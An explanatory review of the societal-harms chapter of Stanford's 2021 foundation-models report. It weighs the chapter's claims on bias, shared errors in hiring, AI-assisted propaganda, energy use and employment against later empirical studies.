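# Societal Harms in Stanford's 2021 Report on Foundation Models

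## The report and how it reasons about harm

In August 2021, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, a group of more than one hundred researchers at Stanford University, published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report of about 200 pages. Foundation models are artificial intelligence (AI) models that developers train once, on a very large and varied body of data, and then reuse for many purposes. The fifth chapter, "Society", discusses how these models might affect people, the economy, the law and the climate.

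The report grew out of an informal group of students, faculty and researchers that formed at Stanford in March 2021. That group became the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (Stanford HAI, 2021) announced the center on 18 August and put its size at more than 175 researchers from at least ten departments. Percy Liang, the computer scientist who directs CRFM, conceived the report's framing, and he and Rishi Bommasani coordinated the writing. Separate teams wrote its 26 sections, which fall into four parts: six sections on capabilities, three on applications (healthcare, law and education), eleven on technology and six on society. The Society chapter takes up 32 of the roughly 160 pages before the references.

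A revised version appeared in July 2022, so some of the wording is newer than the 2021 date suggests. The economics section, for instance, cites a 2022 article by Erik Brynjolfsson, one of that section's authors.

### Foundation models and adaptation

Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and they or others can then adapt it to many tasks. The training usually relies on self-supervision, which means that developers derive the training task automatically from raw data, so nobody has to label examples by hand. Google trained BERT, a language model, by hiding words in sentences and having the model predict them. OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. OpenAI also trained CLIP, which connects language with vision, on pairs of images and texts from the internet.

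Adaptation turns a foundation model into a system for a particular task. One method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of that task. Another is prompting, in which a user describes the task in ordinary language. GPT-3 could do a passable job on many tasks this way, although OpenAI had not trained it for them specifically. When discussing products, Bommasani and colleagues use the word more broadly to include rules that restrict the output, filters for toxic text, and checks of the model's answers against documents. This broader meaning affects judgements about harm, because a model that can produce toxic text may be tolerable inside a product that filters it out.

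The word "foundation", which drew objections, was meant partly as a warning. In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang explain that a foundation is unfinished by itself and may be shaky.

### Judging an unfinished component

A technology's social effects are easier to assess when it has a definite purpose. A foundation model has no definite purpose until someone adapts it, and the Society chapter's reasoning starts from that fact.

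People suffer harm from systems in use, such as a hiring tool or a translation service. How such a system behaves depends on its further training, filters, users and setting as well as on the foundation model. The company that trained the model often did not build or foresee the system, so when it examines the model before release, it is trying to estimate the effects of products that may not exist yet.

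Bommasani and colleagues think examining only finished products is not enough, since many researchers and engineers control only the training of the model and need some way to reason about what they are making. The report's slogan is "think ecosystem, act model". In practice, developers would run tests that stand in for a representative set of likely applications and publish the results, much as makers of metals and plastics issue data sheets for materials that customers will put to many uses.

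The comparison assumes knowledge that was missing in 2021. An engineer can use the data sheet for a steel because long experience connects its figures to the behaviour of a beam. No comparable experience connected a language model's bias score to unfair treatment by a product built on that model. The report leaves that relationship to future work, and it warns that nobody can define useful automatic metrics without considering the social and historical context.

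Developers have not filled the gap since. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers published when they released foundation models. They scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the result) on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64. The comparison favors outsiders because the researchers found their evaluations by searching for work on these subjects, but counted developers' reports whether or not they contained any. The developers' score is still low, and some of their reporting has become less detailed. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for several early models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one.

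Reuel and colleagues faced the same conceptual problem as the 2021 report. They studied only properties that a developer can examine without knowing how the model will be used. They included bias as a useful rough signal, but conceded that it depends on context and is hard to determine for a foundation model alone.

### Five stages and a shared responsibility

Bommasani and colleagues divide the life of a foundation model into five stages: data creation, data curation, training, adaptation and deployment. This division is useful for understanding harms such as one they describe, drawing on research by Koenecke and others. If speech recognition works badly for speakers of African American English, they will be at a disadvantage when employers use it in job interviews or courts use it to transcribe proceedings. An applicant could lose a job this way.

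People speak and someone records them, quite possibly for a purpose unrelated to AI. A company then curates a collection of recordings, and if it takes whatever is plentiful online, the collection may contain few speakers of African American English. The developer that trains the model may accept a low average error rate that hides a high one for this group. Another company adapts the model into an interview tool and may or may not test it on a realistic range of applicants. Finally, an employer deploys the tool and decides whether a person listens to an applicant's recording before rejecting them.

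Each of these parties could have prevented the harm, and each can plausibly blame another. The employer relied on the vendor, the vendor built on a model it could not fully inspect, and the developer never had hiring in mind. Bommasani and colleagues found no widely adopted procedure for dividing responsibility between the model's developer and the application's builder, and no regular channel for passing the applicant's complaint from the builder to the developer. They propose labeling adapted systems so that people can trace a problem to its source. They also propose public records of complaints, because several similar complaints about unrelated products might reveal a fault in the underlying model.

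### Homogenization

A fault of that kind can spread widely because of homogenization, the reuse of the same few models across many applications. Bommasani and colleagues present it as the latest step in a long consolidation. Machine learning let many applications share a learning algorithm, deep learning a network design, and foundation models the model itself. By 2021, almost all the leading language-processing systems were derived from a handful of models such as BERT, RoBERTa, BART and T5. Google was using BERT in its search engine, which had 4 billion users. According to the Axios article *AI's shaky foundations* (2021), Facebook had used BERT as the base for a larger content moderation model.

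Bommasani and Liang explain that developers can concentrate on making one model more robust or less biased, and every application that uses it can benefit. Any defect in the model can spread to those applications too, and Liang called this situation "a double-edged sword". It is riskier than sharing a standard car part because of a property the report calls emergence, which means that the model's abilities arise from training and are not designed one by one. Its makers therefore cannot reliably list its faults before others start building on it.

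Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, provides a later example of both effects. It sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke. Researchers used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, an archive of recordings for studying the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they contained violence or false associations. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts these results and adds that the defect extends to Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, which other developers trained on Whisper's transcripts. *Calm-Whisper* (2025), by contrast, reports a change to the base model that cut invented text on audio without speech by more than 80%, with no loss of accuracy on real speech.

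A derived model does not always inherit the original model's defects, though. Distil-Whisper, for example, invents less text than Whisper does on long recordings. Repairs may also fail to spread. A company that runs an old copy of Whisper, or a model trained on its transcripts, must replace or retrain that model before its customers benefit. One repair is most likely to reach everyone affected by a defect when the developer runs the model on its own computers and can change it for everybody at once.

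In the section on the ethics of scale, "homogenization" also refers to an effect on people. If many employers or lenders rely on the same model, they may all mistakenly reject the same person. A more exact name for this is outcome homogenization. A shared model makes it possible but does not guarantee it, because ten employers might adapt one model so differently that they reject different people.

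### The six sections on society

In its section on inequity and fairness, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* examines how a shared model contributes to unjust treatment. It distinguishes biases in the model from the harms that people experience through applications, and argues that the biases have an outsized effect because so many applications inherit them. The next section covers misuse, defined as using a model for its intended purpose, such as writing text, with the intention of causing harm. The report predicts that disinformation and harassment will become more convincing, cheaper to produce and easier to tailor to individuals, and that the same models could also help to detect such material.

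The environment section offers a cost-benefit equation for judging whether a model's energy use and carbon emissions are justified, but recommends that developers reduce emissions first and report their energy and carbon figures in any case. The legality section covers training data, liability for what models do, and the legal protection of their output. Its main finding is that US law had not settled most of these matters.

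In the economics section, the authors compare foundation models to the steam engine and electricity. They expect substantial productivity gains but see no economic law that would spread them to everyone. The section on ethics of scale covers the consequences of letting a few models, and the few organizations able to build them, influence many decisions. Its authors call for professional norms and for outside audits during a staged release, in which developers widen access gradually so that testing can come first. They also want developers to consider seriously whether to build a given model at all.

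### The evidence behind the chapter

Much of the report is, by its own account, a survey of existing work. The Society chapter adds argument and a few calculations, but no new experiments. In an example it labels hypothetical, the environment section uses other researchers' energy figures to estimate that BERT must serve about 80 tasks before it uses less energy than a new model for each task. The economics section analyzes a US government database in which about 13% of occupations have a primary task related to writing. That figure indicates how much work the models might affect, but not what would happen to the workers.

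Some of the cited evidence is older than the models under discussion. The research on translation systems that default to male pronouns dates from 2013 and 2014, and a well-known test of face recognition on darker skin dates from 2018, before most language researchers had begun to build on models like BERT. These studies document unequal treatment by earlier systems, and it was reasonable to infer that foundation models would repeat it on a larger scale. The misuse section is also mostly forecasts.

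Better evidence was hard to get in 2021, when most public knowledge came from papers and demonstrations and companies kept their data on deployed systems private. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, four months after even the revised version of the report. Companies still keep much of this data private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), which Bommasani and Liang co-wrote, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. New criteria and newly included companies may account for part of the fall, but some firms did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The use of models after release and its effects were among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

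The 2021 report also states some of its limits. The legal analysis centres on US law, with only brief references to European privacy rules. The economics authors say that their short section does not cover every economic effect, and the ethics authors leave many consequences of generative models unexamined. Not every author holds every view in the report. For example, a forecast about disinformation is primarily the view of Antoine Bosselut, Shelby Grossman and Ben Newman, who signed the section on misuse.

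## Experiments on bias, shared errors and disinformation

Since 2021, researchers have run experiments on three claims from the Society chapter: that bias in a foundation model passes to the applications built on it, that applications sharing a model all fail the same people, and that models make propaganda better, cheaper and more personal.

### Bias in the model and harm in the application

The 2021 report distinguishes intrinsic bias, a property of the foundation model itself, from extrinsic harm, which people experience when the model is used in a particular application. A model has an intrinsic bias if it has learned stereotypes about a group, if its training data left the group out, or if it treats one group's perspective as the default. Extrinsic harms include a translation system that refers to every doctor as "he", a chatbot that abuses its user, and software that misreads minority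 patients' clinical notes more often than other patients' notes.

The report makes the fairly strong prediction that a foundation model's internal properties will "significantly" determine many of the harms, because developers expect adapting the model to take little work. If that is right, repairing one model improves many products; otherwise, the effort is better spent on each product separately.

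The authors traced bias to three sources. The first is data, which includes the developer's training data, the examples used in adaptation and whatever users type in. The second is modeling, meaning technical choices such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, which seemed to amplify bias. The third is the modelers themselves, since a team with no speakers of a language may not notice that its data for that language is poor. The authors called technical mitigation "severely limited", judged the methods for measuring or reducing intrinsic bias brittle or ineffectual, and warned that some interventions might make inequity worse.

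Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the claim directly with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They fine-tuned it for two tasks: guessing a person's occupation from an online biography (over 400,000 biographies, 28 occupations) and flagging toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages (just under 130,000 comments). For the biographies, they measured intrinsic bias by how strongly the model favored "she" or "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". They removed the pronouns from the biographies before the classifier saw them, then measured harm by how often it recognized the occupation of people whose biographies had used each pronoun.

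They then altered the model before fine-tuning it, for instance by running a debiasing algorithm or scrambling some of its parameters. This hardly changed the finished classifier, which correctly identified surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography had used "he", however much debiasing the researchers applied. Even a version with no pretraining learned nearly the same pattern of disparities from the biographies (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match). The fine-tuning data explained most of the harm. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the classifier's relative success on them, whereas a large cut in intrinsic bias changed that success by about 0.5%.

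The toxicity task suggests that bias in the foundation model does matter. When the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data, RoBERTa kept almost all of its biases against those terms, while a model without pretraining lost them. RoBERTa had evidently learned from its original training text that "gay" is often an insult, and the classifier marked the word as toxic when it stood alone. The experiment shows that a particular repair failed and that fine-tuning data can create bias by itself, but not that the foundation model contributes nothing. It covers only one fairly small model, in English, on two classification tasks.

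The results are different for prompting. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its main test has 3,160 sentences, each of which mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and the model must decide which worker the pronoun refers to. In half of the sentences, grammar does not determine the answer, so a consistent preference reveals a stereotype. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers calculated how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male, first from the model's raw word probabilities and then from its answers to a prompt. The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. On a separate set of questions, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

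A high correlation means that the same occupations attract the same stereotypes, but it doesn't measure how strong those stereotypes are. Prompting cut the average bias of the largest Llama model from 22% to 10%, which would presumably matter to users, although the pattern didn't change. Prompts meant to remove bias had inconsistent effects. Asking the smaller Llama model to review its own answers made its bias slightly worse. Replacing loaded terms with neutral placeholders before asking again cut the bias from about 27% to under 6%, but the original pattern remained strong in Mistral and Falcon.

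Fine-tuning and prompting probably disagree mainly because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, using new data that has biases of its own, while a prompt leaves the parameters alone and supplies at most a few examples. The models also differ, since RoBERTa fills in hidden words and is far smaller than the models people now prompt. Measurement may be another reason. Steed and colleagues used one kind of score for the model and another for the application, and two unrelated scores can fail to match even when bias does carry over. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of hundreds of trained models that found no reliable correlation between the two kinds of score. Sivakumar and colleagues, who make no claim about cause, avoided this problem by using one score throughout, but they also used the same sentences throughout, so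 some agreement was to be expected.

Newer work complicates the choice between "the model" and "the application", because developers now do a good deal of training between the two. After pretraining a model on raw text, they post-train it on examples and feedback so that it follows instructions. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compares a version of the open model Olmo 3 before and after fine-tuning, the first step of post-training. The fine-tuned version was substantially more biased. Biases that were deeper by the paper's own measure were more likely to match an answer the pretrained model already preferred. Where shallower biases favored new answers, examples in the fine-tuning data accounted for them.

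Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, found an age bias that arose mostly during post-training. They had ten open models choose between pairs of invented job applicants, and compared each model before and after post-training. Post-training lowered older applicants' chance of an interview by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones. Eight of the ten models shifted this way, and IBM's Granite 4 went from no measurable age bias to a 10-point penalty. Most of the models slightly favored Black and female applicants, contrary to what the older literature would suggest. An employer that uses such a model did not cause the age penalty and may not know about it. In that sense the 2021 report was right that a bias in the shared model can reach many products, though the bias need not come from the pretraining data, which was the report's main concern.

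### The same people failing everywhere

The report's section on the ethics of scale describes outcome homogenization, in which reliance on one model "could lead to consistent and arbitrary rejection" of the same individuals, though this is not inevitable.

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three wrongly reject the same person in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. If they use identical software and make identical mistakes, all three reject the same 10% of applicants. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so an audit of any one of them would find no difference.

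Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this into a measure:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

H is 1 when failures are independent. If the systems in the example make identical mistakes, H is 0.1 ÷ 0.001, or 100. Dividing by the separate failure rates matters because inaccurate systems will all fail many of the same people by chance alone.

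That paper's five authors had all worked on the 2021 report, and their results only partly supported it. On three standard datasets for studying fairness, systems that shared training data did fail the same individuals more often. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. With both RoBERTa and the image model CLIP, training only a small final layer on top of the unchanged model produced more homogeneous failures than fine-tuning the whole model. The researchers wrote that this surprised them. It fits the bias experiments rather well, since the more adaptation changes a model, the less the systems built from it resemble each other. These were benchmark exercises, however, in which a "failure" was a classification error rather than a real harm such as losing a job.

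Models can also share mistakes without sharing an origin. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 language models and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of test questions, the two models agreed in 60% of such cases. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, as one would expect from the report, but it was also higher between models that were individually accurate. An employer that chooses a different vendor from its competitors may therefore get less independence from their errors than it hoped for, and the problem may grow as models improve. Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions with known right answers, which hiring decisions do not have.

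Bone and colleagues ran an experiment closer to hiring. It covered 76 occupations, with 121,600 comparisons per model, and counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more often than not. The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% afterwards. If each model's preference were a coin toss, it would be about 1%. After post-training, the rate was 20.1% for applicants over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones.

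Most of the rise is not obviously harmful, though, because post-trained models gave more weight to skills, degrees and past jobs, so their choices agreed more often about who was better qualified. The age gap is harder to justify. The 17.3% figure also cannot be used to estimate how many people are shut out of work, because the applicants were short synthetic profiles rather than full résumés, and each was compared with only one other.

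*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on real applicants. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games, covering 3.4 million people, 4.2 million applications and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. To build a model, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 current employees in a role as examples of whom to recommend. The 1,746 positions in the data relied on only 555 models, and 42 models served more than one company. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, compared with the roughly 3% expected if the four decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of about 42%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% received none, again more than chance would produce.

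The researchers also reran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Even the least successful applicant passed 52. But an applicant would have to try about 25 positions to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. So the lockout is partial. People can get past it by applying to more positions, but those the models reject most often have to apply to the most.

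For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US companies, where rejections looked independent. This comparison makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because the invented applicants were about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, which alone will make some of them fail repeatedly. Pymetrics also reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone at several employers even if the models had little in common. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they cannot say how many rejections were mistakes. The study supports the general worry about shared screening tools, but it does not test the report's claim about foundation models, because the pymetrics models are small classifiers of game play.

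Researchers also disagree about what the harm is. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, a theoretical paper that the report cites, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that firms can make worse decisions as a group when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any of them used before. That harms employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes a harm to applicants, using the case of a man who learned that every firm he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition. The paper proposes judging monoculture by who ends up with a job instead of who gets past the screening. This seems fair, because if the number of vacancies is fixed, spreading rejections more evenly creates no new jobs. The case against monoculture then has to rest on the unfairness of always passing over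 the same people, or on the damage that long unemployment does to them.

### Propaganda and harassment

To support its prediction about costs, the misuse section cites a Russian influence operation aimed at Americans, with a 2017 budget of $12.2 million, and a later campaign that paid American freelancers $75 to $200 per article. A model and a few editors to correct its mistakes could replace the hired writers. As for personalization, Russian accounts once promoted the same message about leaving Syria to Black Lives Matter activists and Texas secessionists, worded differently for each group. A model could tailor such messages to individuals at almost no cost.

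Shelby Grossman, who co-wrote that section, helped to run an early test, published as *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-3 write its own versions of six articles from real covert campaigns, then surveyed 8,221 Americans. Among people who had read no article, 24.4% agreed with the articles' main claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's versions. When a person edited the prompts or discarded the weaker outputs, GPT-3 could match the originals. This supports the prediction about quality and the idea of a small team of editors. But participants read an article because the survey gave it to them, and they gave their opinions straight afterwards, so the study did not test whether the propaganda would attract readers or have a lasting effect.

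Later models are much more persuasive, at least in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that AI influenced people's actions as well as their stated opinions.

Personalization has increased persuasion less than the misuse section expected. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 people. Tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive, while training a model specifically to persuade had a much larger effect.

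Covert influence is closer than open debate to the harm feared in the misuse section, but in one experiment it had almost no effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot subtly argue against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the 3,160 participants' opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. The subject may have seldom come up, in which case the small effect reflects limited exposure more than the covert method. The experiment also covered only one policy. Still, anyone who extrapolates from the debating results to secret manipulation of the public has to explain why the covert effect was so much smaller.

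Unlike the experiments above, *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined a real propaganda operation. DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, began using OpenAI's models in 2023. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. These results fit the prediction about cost better than the one about quality, because the site got more propaganda for its effort, but not much more persuasive propaganda. The study compares one site before and after the change, so other changes at the site could explain part of the increase, and it does not show whether the extra articles changed anyone's vote.

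The misuse section also suggested that foundation models could be good at detecting what other models write. They might learn to recognize new tricks from human feedback, or recognize how false stories typically spread. Early results were poor. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and withdrew it six months later. DCWeekly's operators revealed that they were using a model by leaving their instructions to it in published articles.

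The report's warning about deepfake harassment has proved more accurate. Its example was Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who withdrew from public life for months after someone put her face into a pornographic video. Making a convincing fake then took a skilled person several hours, and the report predicted that models would remove the need for that skill and time. By January 2026, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, would undress people in photographs when asked. Users did this to real women and children until the company restricted the feature after a public outcry. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 had already made it a crime in the United States to publish such images without consent.

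## Measurements and records on energy, jobs and law

The environment, economics and legality sections of the 2021 report make claims that people can now check against electricity figures, payrolls and court rulings.

### The cost-benefit equation

The environment section suggests judging a model M by an equation in dollars:

V(M) = S(M) − C(M) − E(M) − O(M)

V is the model's overall value. S is its net benefit to society and the environment, for example through better healthcare or easier access to justice. C is the social cost of carbon, an estimate in money of the future damage from the carbon dioxide emitted to power the model. E is the price of the energy, plus any strain on the grid. O covers other environmental effects, such as pollution from chip factories and climate damage that C leaves out.

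Suppose that training a model takes 1 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) on a grid that emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh. The electricity costs $137,600 at the report's price of $0.1376 per kWh, a US household rate from April 2021. The 400 tonnes of emissions cost $42,000 at the report's upper figure of $105 per tonne. If O is zero, S has to exceed $179,600. A benefit worth two cents to each of ten million users would be enough.

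A higher carbon price makes little difference. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of $190 per tonne would raise the carbon cost to $76,000 and the benefit needed per user to just over two cents. The result therefore depends on S, which nobody can measure well. Measuring it requires putting a dollar value on every improved diagnosis and every piece of propaganda the model helps to write, and an error of five cents per user would exceed all the other terms combined.

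The report acknowledges that estimates for many of the equation's terms can differ by orders of magnitude, and says the aim is to make developers consider each effect. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) argues that weighing total benefits against total harms misses systemic effects such as the reproduction of social hierarchies. This is a fair objection to using a single sum, because V can still be positive when a model enriches its developer and harms people who will never use it. The report does tell developers to work harder on mitigation in such cases, but the equation doesn't include that advice.

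The equation is more useful for choosing between two models that do the same job, because S is then nearly equal for both and cancels out. A company can therefore choose between two translation models without knowing how much translation benefits the world. The report estimates that a slightly more efficient translation model, running at the scale of a commercial service, could save between 78 and 12,768 kg of carbon dioxide a day, depending on the electricity grid. At $105 per tonne, that is worth between $8 and about $1,340 a day.

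### When reuse saves energy

The report's estimate about BERT compares two ways of doing the same work. A developer can train a small model from scratch for every task, or pretrain BERT once and then use a little energy to fine-tune it for each task. If pretraining takes energy P, fine-tuning takes f per task and training from scratch takes s per task, BERT uses less energy once the number of tasks exceeds P ÷ (s − f). The report puts this break-even point at about 80 tasks.

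The number depends heavily on f. If developers need many attempts to fine-tune the model well, the saving per task shrinks, and the report warns that some foundation models may never break even. Prompting avoids fine-tuning, but a long prompt increases the energy used by every request.

The estimate also covers only training. *Foundational values for foundation models* (2026) accepts that reuse saves energy in training, but argues that large general models are inefficient at any particular job and so use more energy to run. With enough requests, that extra energy could cancel out the savings from training.

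### Energy use after training

Companies have since published some figures for energy per request. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query in June 2025. At Google's figure, the 1 million kWh in the illustration would power about 4.2 billion prompts. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion a day in July 2025, so a service of that size would match the training energy in under two days. The largest models take far more energy to train, so their use would take longer to match it.

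Google's figure excludes training and covers only text, and as a median, it gives little information about the most demanding requests. Altman did not explain how OpenAI calculated its number. An AI agent can also use far more energy on one instruction than these figures suggest, because it works through a task in many steps and may call a model hundreds of times.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that energy use per AI task was falling at an unprecedented rate, but that more users and more demanding uses were outweighing the savings, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data centers' electricity demand rose by 17% in 2025. Demand from AI-focused centers rose by 50%, Jones (2026) reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*.

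In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency put data centers' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projected 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects 1,000 TWh for 2030, which implies growth of about 16% a year, close to the 2025 rate. These totals include other work, such as storing files and streaming video, so they overstate what foundation models use.

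The report anticipated some of this, warning that serving millions of requests could take substantial energy. It also noted that its advice to choose clean grids applied mainly to training. Training can happen almost anywhere, but a chatbot has to answer quickly, so it often has to run on computers near its users. For such services the report recommended more efficient models, which has remained more useful than its advice on location. Companies could regain some choice of location with agents that work for hours without a person waiting.

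Choosing a clean grid reduces emissions less as demand grows. The report's example of a clean grid is Québec's, which runs on hydroelectricity and exports some of its power to the United States. If a new data center uses power that Québec would have exported, an American gas plant may make up the difference. One training run has little effect, but an industry that doubles its consumption needs new clean power as well as locations on clean grids.

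### Jobs and wages

The economics section describes foundation models as a general-purpose technology. Economists use this term for inventions, such as the steam engine, that spread through most industries, keep improving and lead to other inventions that depend on them. Such a technology can substitute for workers or complement them. Demand for copywriters falls if an agency produces the same advertisements with fewer of them. But if programmers can write more code per hour, software becomes cheaper, and customers may want so much more of it that companies hire more programmers.

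The report linked about 13% of occupations to writing, and employers pay people in those occupations more than $675 billion a year. That sum covers all their work, including meetings and other tasks that a language model might not affect.

The report predicted that models would help people in many creative jobs more than replace them, because models still had serious limitations when working alone on open-ended tasks. That reason has weakened. For example, AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on SWE-Bench, a software engineering test, in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. An early study also went against the prediction. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing and similar work on Upwork won about 2% fewer contracts and earned about 5% less. Salaried writers may have fared better, because freelancers are easier to stop hiring.

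There is also good evidence that AI can complement workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the economics section, worked with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond to study more than 5,000 customer support agents. An AI assistant raised the number of problems the agents resolved per hour by about 15%, and less experienced agents gained the most. But an employer whose staff get more done may need fewer new recruits.

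Payroll records suggest that this may be happening. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development, with others of the same age. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the others, while experienced workers' employment was stable. The comparison allowed for shocks to individual companies, so a company-wide hiring freeze should not explain the gap. Most of the decline was in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist them with it, as the report's distinction between substitution and complementing would predict.

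The August 2026 revision, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarized in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, extends the data to June 2026, when the gap was 19%. On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, according to the Chinese article *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), which attributes the gap mainly to reduced hiring. The earlier figure of 16% was calculated differently, so the increase should not be measured from it.

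Brynjolfsson and colleagues now describe their findings as early indicators rather than causal estimates. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

A relative gap can also exaggerate the loss of work. If exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and 10 move from the exposed occupations to the less exposed ones, the exposed occupations then employ 90 and the others 110. That is 18% fewer, although nobody is out of work.

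This may help explain why Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026. They used a government household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the recent graduates' rate, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase.

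Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) is stronger evidence against large early effects. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including journalism and marketing, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but neither their earnings nor their hours changed measurably, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. The data end in 2024, before agents became common, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones.

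Evidence on pay is contradictory. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted employment more than pay. But Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment company Apollo, found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations where people use AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was largest among the lowest earners. Low-paid workers had received unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so their wage growth would probably have slowed anyway, and that slowdown is hard to separate from the effect of AI.

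A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which covers a larger group of workers, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, as Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing jobs reflect reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and they name higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring as possible causes besides AI. The timing is another reason for caution about blaming AI, because ChatGPT was only five months old in April 2023 and few companies can have reorganized around it.

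SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and 9% linked a promotion to it. The survey does not settle AI's effect on jobs either, because people who were never hired cannot report losing a job, and people who were laid off may not know the real reason.

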